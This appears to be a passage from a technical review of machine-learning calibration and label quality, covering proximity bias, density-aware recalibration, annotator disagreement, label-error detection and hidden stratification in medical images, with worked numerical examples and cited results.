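Take a classifier with two classes, "normal" and "abnormal". Its confidence depends only on the difference $s$ between the two scores, through the formula $1/(1 + e^{-|s|})$. Both scores are linear in the vector $z$, so $s$ is zero on a flat boundary and grows in proportion to the distance $t$ from it:

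$$|s| = \lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert \, t$$

If $\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert = 1$, the confidence is 73% at one unit from the boundary, 95% at three units and 99.995% at ten.

The number of training films near $z$ does not appear in this formula. Suppose all the "normal" training films lie between one and three units from the boundary. A strange film ten units out on the same side then gets the label "normal" with more confidence than any training film, although the model has no data there.

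Training also makes the output layer steeper. Once every training film is on the correct side of the boundary, doubling the weights lowers the training loss further because it raises the confidence of answers that are already right. At one unit from the boundary, doubling the weights raises confidence from 73% to 88%, whether or not there are training films nearby.

Sparse regions don't always produce high confidence, though. Confidence doesn't change when an input moves parallel to the boundary, so an isolated film close to the boundary still gets about 50%. How often isolated inputs get too much confidence therefore has to be measured.

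### Proximity bias in 504 image classifiers

*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 504 public ImageNet models. It measured the density around an image by its proximity, $D(x) = \exp(-d_K(z))$, where $d_K(z)$ is the mean distance from the image's representation $z$ to its $K = 10$ nearest neighbours in the layer before the output. Proximity approaches 1 in dense regions and 0 in sparse ones. The neighbours came from held-out validation images instead of the training set, because a validation set is available whenever someone calibrates a model.

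Models are less confident on isolated images on average, so a fair comparison of accuracy has to hold confidence constant. Xiong and colleagues sorted the validation images into five equal groups by proximity and kept the highest and lowest groups. They paired images of similar confidence across the two groups and discarded pairs whose confidences differed by more than 0.05. If 70% confidence meant the same thing everywhere, the model would be equally accurate on both matched groups. They call any difference in accuracy proximity bias.

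Over 80% of the models showed a statistically significant difference, and 72% still did after correction for multiple tests. Most models were less accurate on the isolated images. With matched groups of 10,000 images or more, a difference of about one percentage point is enough to be significant, so these percentages show that the bias is common but not that it is large. More accurate models tended to show more of this bias, and among them, transformers showed more than convolutional networks.

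Overfitting is a likely contributor to this overconfidence. For images with low proximity, accuracy was 31.67 percentage points lower on the validation set than on the training set, while for images with high proximity the gap was only 0.6 points. The network was accurate enough on isolated training images to justify high confidence on them, but it was less accurate on new images in the same regions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this may explain the overconfidence, but they did not test the explanation, for example by reducing the overfitting and measuring the bias again.

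### Errors that cancel out in the average

Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence, divides all of a model's scores by a single number $T$ chosen on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence on every input. On the 504 models, temperature scaling left proximity bias almost unchanged.

In an example from Xiong and colleagues, half of all inputs lie in a sparse region, where the model is right 50% of the time, and half lie in a dense region, where it is right 90% of the time. Its confidence is 70% on every input. This matches its overall accuracy, so the expected calibration error is 0, even though the model is overconfident in the sparse region and underconfident in the dense one.

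Proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE) takes the gap between accuracy and confidence separately at each level of proximity, and only then averages:

$$\text{PIECE} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P, D}\left[\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P, D) - \hat P\,\bigr|\,\right]$$

Here $\hat P$ is the stated confidence and $\hat Y = Y$ means that the prediction is correct. In the example, PIECE is $\tfrac12|0.5 - 0.7| + \tfrac12|0.9 - 0.7| = 0.2$. Temperature scaling can only replace 0.7 with the same number $c$ for both groups. For any $c$ between 0.5 and 0.9, the two gaps add up to 0.4, so PIECE stays at 0.2. Outside that range it is higher. The same limit applies to every method that uses only the confidence.

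Errors in real models can stay hidden in this way too. Xiong and colleagues calibrated a large vision transformer on ordinary photographs and tested it on 50,000 sketches of the same classes. With isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy, the expected calibration error was 0.28 percentage points, but PIECE was 4.24. Some of that difference is noise, because PIECE divides the images into 150 bins of about 333 each, and in a bin with a true accuracy of 0.7, chance alone moves the observed accuracy by about two points on average.

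### The trust score

Methods that use neighbours to check a classifier are older than the work on proximity bias. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a trust score that takes two steps to compute:

- For each class, discard a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples, those with the lowest density, since they may be outliers.
- For a new example, divide the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class by the distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.

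Suppose a film lies 6 units from the nearest "normal" film and 2 units from the nearest "abnormal" one. If the model predicts "normal", the trust score is 2/6, or 0.33, which is a warning that the prediction may be wrong. If it predicts "abnormal", the score is 3.

The trust score is a ratio of distances, so it doesn't reflect how far a film is from both classes. A film 60 and 20 units from the two classes gets the same scores as one 6 and 2 units away, though it lies in a much emptier region. The trust score therefore detects when a model's prediction differs from the class of the nearest training examples, but it detects sparsity only indirectly.

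Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a high trust score means the model probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the class with the highest true probability. Even that classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap, so a high score does not guarantee a correct answer. In experiments on five small tabular datasets, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the model's own confidence did. On image data it gave little or no improvement, and the result for CIFAR-100 was essentially negative.

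### Adding density to the confidence

The trust score ranks predictions but does not give a probability. Xiong and colleagues propose ProCal, a method with two versions. Both estimate the chance that a prediction is correct from the model's confidence and the input's proximity.

The version for continuous confidences starts from a held-out set with known labels. It separates the correct predictions from the wrong ones and fits a kernel density to each group, in a plane with confidence on one axis and proximity on the other. Bayes' rule then combines them. If $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the two densities at a new point, and the held-out set contains $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong predictions, the corrected confidence is

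$$\frac{f_+}{f_+ + f_- \cdot n_-/n_+}.$$

Suppose that 800 held-out predictions are correct and 200 are wrong, and that at a confidence of 0.7 and a low proximity, the density is $f_+ = 0.5$ for correct predictions and $f_- = 2$ for wrong ones. The ratio of wrong to correct predictions is $200/800 = 0.25$, so the corrected confidence is $0.5/(0.5 + 2 \times 0.25) = 0.5$. This method estimates densities over only two variables, confidence and proximity, which avoids estimating a density in hundreds of dimensions.

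The other version, for methods that output only a few distinct confidence values, sorts the held-out predictions into bins by confidence and proximity and shifts each confidence by a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in its bin. Xiong and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.5$ because estimates of the gap are unreliable in small bins. In their two-group example, this moves the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 in the sparse region and from 0.7 to 0.8 in the dense region, which halves PIECE.

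For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered PIECE from 8.9 percentage points to 5.5, ProCal alone lowered it to 3.4, and using both lowered it to 2.6. On the sketches, adding ProCal to isotonic regression lowered PIECE from 4.24 to 2.73 but raised the ordinary calibration error from 0.28 to 1.22.

Density-aware calibration, which Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, introduced, gives each input its own temperature. For each layer $l$ of the network, it finds the distance $s_l$ from the input's vector to its $k$-th nearest training vector. It then divides the scores by

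$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l s_l.$$

The weights $w_l$ can be fitted using only held-out data from the original distribution. They cannot be negative, so a larger distance never raises the confidence. If two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98% with $S = 1$, 88% with $S = 2$ and 73% with $S = 4$. Earlier layers help because they can retain information about an unusual image that the last layer has discarded.

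Tomani and colleagues tested the method on images with 18 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and averaged the calibration error over all severity levels. For a VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the error was 34.4 points without calibration, 11.5 with temperature scaling and 6.5 when density-aware calibration was added. For a ResNet152 on ImageNet, the errors were 10.5, 4.5 and 3.5 points. The two steps together did not reduce the error of a vision transformer, which was 3.8 points before and after.

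### The same answer with a different confidence

Density-aware calibration divides all the scores for an input by the same positive number, so the class with the highest score stays the same. If the model classifies an untreated pneumothorax as "normal" with 98% confidence, recalibration may reduce this to 60%, but the prediction is still "normal". The patient benefits only if the hospital has a rule for uncertain films, such as having a radiologist read every film below 90% confidence.

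Dividing the scores by a temperature also cannot bring the confidence below $1/C$ with $C$ classes, or 50% with two. The worst group that Yang and colleagues measured on CheXpert had an accuracy of 41.7%, so even the best temperature for that group would leave the model overconfident by at least 8.3 points. ProCal can output a confidence below 50%. With two classes, this would mean that the other answer is more likely to be right, but with more classes it would not show which answer to choose.

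Recalibration also depends on errors in held-out data. If the held-out set has no side-lying films, ProCal's correction assumes that the model is as accurate on them as on other isolated films with the same confidence.

### Calibrating each neighbourhood

That assumption can be wrong, because two regions may be equally sparse and still differ in how reliable the model is. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two equally dense regions where the model predicts a probability of 0.6 in both, but the true frequencies are 0.55 and 0.65. A correction based on confidence and density treats the regions as one, and if they are equally large, it returns 0.6 for both.

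Barbera and colleagues propose local calibration as a stricter standard. For each input, they estimate the local class frequencies by averaging labels with a kernel that gives the most weight to the nearest neighbours. A model is locally calibrated if its predicted probabilities are within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of these estimates at every input. They prove that, with unlimited data, the class frequencies of dense and sparse inputs with the same predicted probabilities can then differ by at most about $2\varepsilon$, summed over the classes.

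To get closer to this standard, they add a small network, called a LoCal Net, to a trained classifier. The network takes the classifier's vectors and produces new, shorter vectors and new scores. Its training loss penalises the distance between the predicted probabilities and the local frequencies, and rewards vectors whose neighbours have the same label. After training, the network no longer needs to look up neighbours.

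On TissueMNIST, a set of cell images in eight classes, the average local calibration error fell from 0.077 to 0.041 with temperature scaling and to 0.014 with a LoCal Net. The LoCal Net also raised accuracy from 60.3% to 63.0%, because it relearns the representation and can therefore change the predicted class as well as the confidence. The largest local error fell only from 0.97 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluation used the same kernel width as training, which favours the LoCal Net over the other methods.

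This standard is hardest to apply in sparse regions, where there are few data either to train the model or to check its confidence. If the true frequency of a class is 0.5, an estimate from 100 equally weighted neighbours has a standard error of 0.05, but one from four neighbours has a standard error of 0.25. A wider kernel includes more neighbours, but they are farther away and may have different class frequencies.

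### Rejecting predictions

A simpler option is to withhold predictions in sparse regions. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) embed all of ImageNet's training images with a separate model. They accept a classifier's prediction only if at least $N$ training images lie within a distance $L$ of the new image. They chose $N$ and $L$ using part of ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of similar photographs, and tested the filter on the rest and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions.

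They measured the gain in accuracy as the filter accepted between 10% and 100% of images, on a scale where 0 is no gain and 1 is perfect accuracy throughout. With the best embedding model, the gain for a mid-sized transformer was 0.43 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.19 on ObjectNet. The gain may not come from density alone, since Ji and colleagues found that rejecting CIFAR-100 images by entropy worked about as well as rejecting them by density.

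Kazanskii and Kasianov also tested whether density could distinguish the new images from ImageNet's own. The AUROC was 0.85 for ObjectNet but only 0.59 for ImageNet-V2, where three established detectors also scored between 0.57 and 0.62. The filter was therefore useful on ImageNet-V2 even though density could barely distinguish those images from ImageNet's.

### Unseen subtypes that look familiar

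A model can also be overconfident about new kinds of input that do not look isolated in its representation space. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained classifiers on broad classes but left some subtypes of each class out of training. For example, a model might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars and then have to classify a ship. They used three sets of classes from ImageNet and one from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. A ResNet-50 gave these results, with calibration error in percentage points:

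| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen subtypes | Mean confidence, seen → unseen subtypes | Calibration error on unseen subtypes, before → after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 classes | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 21.7 → 17.8 |
| ImageNet, 17 living classes | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 27.6 → 19.6 |
| ImageNet, 26 non-living classes | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 26.5 → 18.7 |
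| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 19.3 → 8.3 |

To test whether any loss of accuracy has this effect, Su and colleagues degraded images of the seen subtypes with corruptions such as blur and noise until accuracy fell as much as it had on unseen subtypes. Confidence dropped by an average of 17.3 points on the corrupted images, compared with 9.9 on the unseen subtypes.

Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well within the unseen subtypes. On the three ImageNet sets, the AUROC was 0.15 to 0.18 lower than on seen subtypes. Rescaling that keeps the confidences in the same order cannot recover this loss. A temperature fitted to the unseen subtypes removed most of the average overconfidence, but using it requires knowing which inputs come from unseen subtypes.

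Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average in representation space did not identify unseen subtypes. It ranked them as slightly less novel than seen ones, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.47. Training on broad labels moves the representations of a class's subtypes closer together, and unseen subtypes are placed among them. A measure based on nearest neighbours might do better, since it can detect gaps within a class.

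A richer representation, from a frozen feature extractor already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 finer classes, raised the AUROC on the 25-class task from 0.45 to 0.75. It also reduced the difference in calibration error between unseen and seen subtypes from 19.2 to 12.8 points.

Across the 25 ImageNet classes, overconfidence on unseen subtypes was higher in classes with fewer seen subtypes (rank correlation −0.82). Su and colleagues also varied the number of subtypes while keeping the number of training images per class constant. Increasing the number of subtypes from one to four reduced the difference in calibration error from 31 to 23 points.

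## Overlapping classes and inconsistent labels

A chest X-ray with a faint shadow may have hundreds of close neighbours in representation space, half labelled "pneumonia" and half "normal". The model's errors in that region are not due to a shortage of data.

### Why neighbours have different labels

Two almost identical films can end up with opposite labels for several reasons:

- *True ambiguity.* The shadow could be pneumonia or an old scar, and nothing in the image settles which. Only further information, such as a later film, would help.
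- *Different thresholds.* One radiologist reports pneumonia when the suspicion exceeds 40%, another only above 60%. They see the same thing but disagree on every film in between, always in the same direction.
- *Mistakes.* A radiologist overlooks the shadow or clicks the wrong box, and would correct the label on a second look.

A dataset with one label per film doesn't record which of these happened. Repeated readings help separate them, since a radiologist who sees a film twice will usually correct a slip but apply the same threshold again. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025), which studies language data, warns against treating disagreement between annotators, difficulty for a model and noise in the data as the same thing, although they often occur together.

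### The error that no classifier can avoid

Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has label $c$. The best possible classifier always picks the most probable label, and is wrong whenever the actual label is a different one. Its average error rate is called the Bayes error:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_c p(c \mid x)\right]$$

Suppose a classifier has to separate two equally common classes, A and B, using a single measurement $x$. In each class, $x$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at −1 for A and at 1 for B. The best rule is to answer B when $x$ is positive and A otherwise. This rule misclassifies a B example if $x$ falls more than one standard deviation below B's centre, which has a probability of 0.159. The error rate for A is the same, so the Bayes error is about 16%, however many training examples there are.

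Most of these errors lie near the boundary. At a point $x$, the best guess is wrong with probability $1/(1 + e^{2|x|})$, which is 50% at $x = 0$, 27% at 0.5, 12% at 1 and 2% at 2. The density of examples is also highest at $x = 0$, at 0.242 compared with 0.226 at the centre of each class, so a density estimate would not flag the least predictable inputs.

A second measurement, independent of the first and just as informative, would halve the Bayes error to about 8%. The Bayes error therefore depends on which inputs are used. A feature extractor $g$ can raise it by discarding information but can never lower it, because anything an output layer computes from $g(x)$ could also be computed from $x$.

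For two classes, *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the Bayes error without training a classifier. It uses soft labels, which give the probability of each class. The estimate is the probability of the less likely class, averaged over all examples. If three films have a 50%, 90% and 100% probability of pneumonia, the estimate is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or 20%.

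This estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are exact, but *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) points out that only an oracle would know them. Using the votes of a few annotators instead makes films seem less ambiguous than they are. If 60% of all radiologists would report pneumonia on a film and five of them vote, the smaller side gets 30% of the votes on average, although 40% of all radiologists would not report pneumonia.

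### What a majority vote records

Most datasets keep only the winner of the vote. In the example with five radiologists, the chance that at least three vote for pneumonia is

$$10\,(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5\,(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.683.$$

The recorded label is therefore "pneumonia" only 68% of the time. A model that always predicts the more likely label would be right on 68% of films like this one, and all its errors would come from the choice of voters. With three voters its accuracy would be 65%, and with 101 it would be about 98%.

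The limit is lower still on films where the vote was close. If a share $p$ of radiologists favours pneumonia, the chance that pneumonia won, given a 3–2 split, is

$$\frac{p^3(1-p)^2}{p^3(1-p)^2 + p^2(1-p)^3} = p,$$

or 60% in the example. A test set made up only of close votes therefore has a low maximum score for any classifier.

### Close votes on offensive tweets

MD-Offense is a collection of 10,753 tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US election and racial justice. Five Americans judged whether each tweet was offensive, and the majority decided the label. Leonardelli and colleagues, who published it in 2021, reported that classifiers had an F1 score of about 0.91 on unanimous tweets but only 0.62 on tweets with a 3–2 vote. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that are found.)

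*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop with six other language models. The accuracy of the best model, RoBERTa-Large, fell from 95.4% to 61.5%.

A rough calculation suggests how much of this drop comes from the labels. It assumes that the share of people who would call a tweet offensive is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and that the five votes are independent. A model that always predicted the label most people would choose would then agree with the majority vote on 98% of unanimous tweets, 89% of 4–1 tweets and 66% of 3–2 tweets.

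| Vote | Test tweets | Best possible accuracy (rough) | RoBERTa-Large accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1,292 | 98% | 95.4% |
| 4–1 | 909 | 89% | 82.2% |
| 3–2 | 856 | 66% | 61.5% |

The limit is 33 points lower for tweets with 3–2 votes than for tweets with unanimous votes, and the model's accuracy is 34 points lower. The assumption implies that each kind of vote makes up a third of the tweets. Unanimous votes are somewhat more common than that in the test set, so the true limits are probably a little higher. Even so, most of the drop in accuracy seems to come from the labels.

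### How Mapper describes the representation space

Rair and colleagues also examined where the disputed tweets lie in RoBERTa-Large's representation space. They used Mapper, an algorithm that summarises a cloud of points as a graph:

1. A function called a lens turns each vector into a single number, such as its position along the line between the two class averages.
2. Mapper divides the range of this number into overlapping intervals. Rair and colleagues used 40 intervals with a 30% overlap.
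3. Within each interval, it clusters the points by their distances in the original space, which here has 1,024 dimensions. Each cluster becomes a node of the graph.
4. It draws an edge between two nodes if they share a point, which can happen because the intervals overlap.

Nodes that are linked by edges, directly or through other nodes, form a connected component. Unlike a flat map, the graph uses distances in the full space to form its clusters, but it still depends on the lens. Rair and colleagues therefore averaged the results over six lenses, two of which were random directions.

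They then measured how many components were at least 90% pure, meaning that at least 90% of their tweets had the same label. When the labels were the model's predictions, 99.5% of components met this threshold on unanimous tweets and 98.0% on 3–2 tweets. When the labels were the annotators' majority labels, 81.8% met it on unanimous tweets, 54.8% on 4–1 tweets and 31.5% on 3–2 tweets. The model therefore gives nearly all tweets in a region the same label, even where the annotators' majority labels are mixed.

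High purity in the predictions is not very surprising, because the output layer computes them from these same vectors. Purity also varies between models, and with BERT-Base only 59% of components passed on the 3–2 tweets. The clustering step discards points that fit no cluster, and with two of the lenses it discarded more than a quarter of the 3–2 tweets. Rair and colleagues note that the discarded tweets were often ambiguous or near the boundary, so leaving them out probably makes the regions look purer.

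The low purity of the true labels is also partly unavoidable. If the label of a tweet with a 3–2 vote is close to random, no arrangement of the vectors can make the labels in a region agree. The model's confidence is a better sign of failure than low purity. Rair and colleagues show three tweets with 3–2 votes from mixed components. The model was between 96% and 97% confident about each, although it disagreed with the majority on two of them.

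### Hate speech and three ways of training

If a majority vote hides disagreement, an obvious remedy is to train on the individual votes. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested this on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained the language model BERT in three ways:

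- on the majority label,
- on soft labels, so that two votes for hate speech and one for offensive become probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33,
- with a separate output layer for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, averaging the 106 sets of probabilities to get a prediction.

The table compares disputed posts with those on which all three annotators agreed. The last row covers the models' errors on boundary posts, which some annotators labeled hate speech and the rest labeled offensive.

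| | Majority label | Soft labels | Per-annotator outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Mean confidence on boundary errors | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels were unlikely to raise accuracy much. If 60% of annotators would choose "offensive", a model trained on soft labels should learn to output 0.6, but its best single guess is still "offensive". Soft labels can make the model's confidence better calibrated, and its confidence did fall on boundary errors.

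Per-annotator outputs lowered confidence on errors further, from 0.710 to 0.495, but also reduced accuracy. Muhumuza and colleagues call this better calibration, but a model that is unsure about everything would also have low confidence on its errors, and they do not report confidence on the boundary posts that the model got right. Averaging the 106 outputs also merges the separate opinions again, as they acknowledge, so this is a weak test of what the individual outputs had learned.

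Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates at the boundary between hate speech and offensive language. One figure they give for this is 42.6%, the share of disputed test-set posts (405 of 950) that had only the labels "hate speech" and "offensive". In the other 57.4%, at least one annotator had chosen "normal".

The other is a chi-square test of how often annotators disagreed on posts in each label category ($\chi^2 = 135.2$, $p < 0.0001$). They disagreed on 372 of 548 offensive posts (67.9%), 300 of 594 hate speech posts (50.5%) and 278 of 782 normal posts (35.5%). The test shows that these rates differ, but not whether disagreements are especially common at the boundary between hate speech and offensive language. "Offensive" is the middle category, so annotators can confuse it with either hate speech or normal posts. The counts also add up to 1,924 posts, although the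 paper gives the size of the test set as 1,892.

The annotators had also marked the words that led to their decision, which can help distinguish disagreements caused by different thresholds from those caused by careless reading. For each pair of annotators on a boundary post, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words that both had marked by the number that either had marked. The average was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Annotators who disagreed had therefore usually looked at the same words, which fits the idea that their thresholds differed. This evidence is fairly weak, because someone who misses the irony in a post may still mark the same slur as everyone else.

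With three annotators per post, a 2–1 split can mean that a third of people would disagree, or that one person misread the post. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these cases with their data, and HateXplain doesn't include the annotators' backgrounds. Collecting more votes per post would show how evenly opinion is split, and asking the same people again would show how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness.

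### Detecting wrong labels

If the conflict comes from mistakes, one can look for the wrong labels and correct or remove them. A widely used method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019). It works as follows:

1. Split the data into several parts, and predict the labels of each part with a model trained on the others. No example then gets its prediction from a model that has seen its label.
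2. For each class, compute the average probability that the model gives to the class on examples with that label. This is the threshold for the class.
3. If an example labelled "normal" has a probability of "abnormal" above the threshold for "abnormal", count it as probably abnormal. The counts for all pairs of labels form a table called the confident joint.
4. Rescale the table to estimate how often each true class gets each label, and thus how many labels are wrong.
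5. Remove about that many examples. According to *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025), one can choose those with the least confidence in their own label, those that look most like a specific other class, or only those that meet both criteria.

The thresholds account for a model being more confident about some classes than others. If films labelled "abnormal" get an average probability of 0.8 for that class, a film labelled "normal" counts as a likely error if its probability of being "abnormal" is 0.9, but not if it is 0.7.

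Neighbour-based detection compares each example's label with those of its nearest training examples in representation space. It might, for instance, check the ten nearest and flag the example if most of them have a different label. This works only if the representation still places a mislabelled example near others of its true class, and long training can move it away from them.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem on CIFAR-10 images with the noisiest of several sets of human labels, in which 39.4% of the labels were wrong. After two passes through the training data, the neighbour vote flagged 45.0% of the images. After 40 passes, when the model had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, it flagged only 9.0%, because training had moved the mislabelled images towards the classes they were labelled as.

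Li, Fan and colleagues' own method uses gradients, which describe how each parameter would have to change to fit an example better. When a model memorises an example's label, the gradient becomes small, but the pattern of which parameters it would change stays largely the same. They compare this pattern with the average pattern of each class, then repeat the comparison with the label switched to the closest other class. If the match is better after the switch, they flag the example.

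In 11 tests with wrong labels, 94% of the examples the gradient method flagged were mislabelled, compared with 85% for confident learning. Confident learning estimated the number of errors more accurately, at 93% of the true number on average, compared with 74% for the gradient method. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, confident learning flagged 4.6% of images and the gradient method flagged 1.0%. Some of these may be real mistakes, since earlier audits found errors in the CIFAR labels, but Li, Fan and colleagues count them as false alarms.

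Two other studies from 2026 tested detection on medical images:

- Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, fit a Gaussian cloud to each class in a simplified representation space and flag an example if the other class explains it at least twice as well. They switched 5% of the labels in a set of chest X-rays at random. Their method found 84.7% of the switched labels, confident learning 42.3%, and a version of confident learning based on neighbours 53.3%. Among the flagged films, 84%, 94% and 80% respectively were truly mislabelled.
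- Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, used real errors. They compared labels that software had extracted from the reports in CheXpert with the majority vote of five radiologists. Confident learning had an F1 score of 68.9%, a neighbour-based method called SimiFeat 70.3%, and their own method 83.6%.

For each example, the method by Li, Zheng and colleagues takes the entropy of the prediction at every training pass, counts it as positive if the prediction matches the label and negative if it doesn't, and adds up the results. A difficult but correctly labelled example tends to start negative and become positive, while a mislabelled one tends to stay negative. Entropy alone could not separate the two, since a mislabelled mole and a difficult, correctly labelled one had almost identical entropy curves.

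### Wrong labels near the class boundary

Randomly switched labels are easier to find than the mistakes people make, because people mostly confuse similar classes. Li, Fan and colleagues replaced correct labels with wrong ones in data covering 1,000 species of plants and animals. Their method found 97% of the wrong labels when the replacement was a random species, but only 49% when it was a related one.

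They also used CIFAR-10H, which has many annotators' answers for each image, and labeled each image with one randomly chosen annotator's answer. Of the resulting wrong labels, 62% were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels. The method found 11–18% of the wrong labels on these harder images and 39% on the rest. Detection is therefore least reliable where the classes overlap, which is also where annotators make the most mistakes.

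It can fail almost completely if annotators make the same mistake throughout the data. RVL-CDIP is a standard test for document classification, with 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies in 16 categories. Seven students checked every page over about two years, as Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report, and found 10.5% of the labels to be wrong:

- 5.2% of pages fitted none of the 16 categories,
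- 3.8% belonged in a different category,
- 1.5% fitted their own category and at least one other.

The reviewers marked another 1.0% as unsure. In the category "letter", 31% of labels were wrong, and the reviewers changed 84% of the letters they relabelled to "memo". The original dataset had no written definition of either category.

A model trained on such labels learns to classify certain memos as letters, so it doesn't flag those memos when they are labelled "letter". When Larson and Leach applied confident learning to the test pages with eleven different models, it found only 10.5–22.8% of the wrong or uncertain labels, and the fewest with the most accurate model. Cross-validation doesn't help, because every part of the data contains the same mistake.

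### Deleting rare but correct examples

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that missing a wrong label usually does more harm than deleting a correct one, especially in large datasets with many similar examples. When they removed the flagged films from a training set with 10% wrong labels, the error rate on a clean test set fell by 34%, compared with 6% for confident learning.

However, the correctly labelled examples that get deleted tend to be ones the model misclassifies. When Li, Fan and colleagues applied their method to the original CIFAR-100 labels after only two passes of training, it flagged 65% of the images that the model still misclassified and 3.6% of the others. A rare but correctly labelled example can look like a mistake because the model misclassifies it, so automatic cleaning may remove much of a small subgroup.

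Deleting flagged images could harm small subgroups while barely changing average accuracy. With the original CIFAR-100 labels, deleting the 1.2% of images flagged using the fully trained model's gradients changed average accuracy by only about 0.1 points, but this doesn't show whether small subgroups were harmed. Having an expert review the flagged images is slower but avoids this risk.

### Model failures and faulty test labels

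Wrong test labels can make a model look worse than it is. Larson and Leach corrected the labels in RVL-CDIP, fixed its other defects and retrained 13 models, which were then 0.9 to 2.9 points more accurate.

Wrong labels can also make a model look better. The highest reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, although the reviewers rejected 10.8% of the test labels. Even if all the model's apparent errors were on rejected labels, it must have reproduced at least 89% of those labels. Consistent labeling mistakes make this possible because a model can learn to predict them. Another likely reason is that 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* points out that a suspiciously high score can be a sign of such overlap between training and test data.

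On ambiguous inputs, correcting the labels does not help, because no single label is right. The rough calculation for the tweets suggests that RoBERTa-Large's 61.5% on close votes is within about five points of what any model could achieve. The hate speech models may have more room to improve. With three voters and two possible labels, the same calculation gives a limit of about 69% on split votes. The three models scored between 55% and 61% on the boundary posts, but they could also choose a third label, so the comparison is loose.

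A fairer test compares the model's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label. If 60% of people would call a tweet offensive, a model that gives 60% is correct, and one that gives 97% is overconfident even if its answer matches the majority. By this standard, overconfidence in regions where classes overlap is a failure of the model, but much of the low accuracy there isn't.

This comparison requires several votes for each test item, and a model's own uncertainty is a poor substitute. Mickus and colleagues compared human disagreement with several measures of difficulty from 29 language models, including their confidence. The correlations were positive but fairly low, and the relationship was neither linear nor consistently increasing. Choosing the items on which a model is least confident would therefore miss many on which people disagree.

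## Small subgroups hidden inside a class

A model can also fail on X-rays whose labels are undisputed. The classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined was much better at recognising a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) when the patient had already been treated with a chest drain. They call this problem hidden stratification, in which a class contains several distinct kinds of example that the labels don't distinguish, and the model does badly on at least one. A coarse label such as "pneumothorax" hides the failure in both training and testing.

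### The arithmetic of a hidden failure

Suppose a test set has 1,000 films showing some disease, and 50 of them show a rare form of it. If the model recognises 97% of the common form and 60% of the rare one, its accuracy on the class is

$$0.95 \times 97\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 95.2\%.$$

A reader can't tell from the 95.2% figure that the model misses two in five patients with the rare form. If it missed three in five, the figure would fall by only one point.

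Someone who knows which 50 films show the rare form can measure the subgroup directly, but not precisely. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.14,$$

so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 46% and 74%. That is enough to show that the model is worse on the rare form, but too vague to tell whether a new version that scores 70% is an improvement. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 cases of the rare form, which means collecting about 7,400 films of the disease.

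### Why the model fails on a subgroup

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list four causes, which often act together:

- *Too few examples.* The rare form contributes little to the training loss, so the model can ignore it at little cost.
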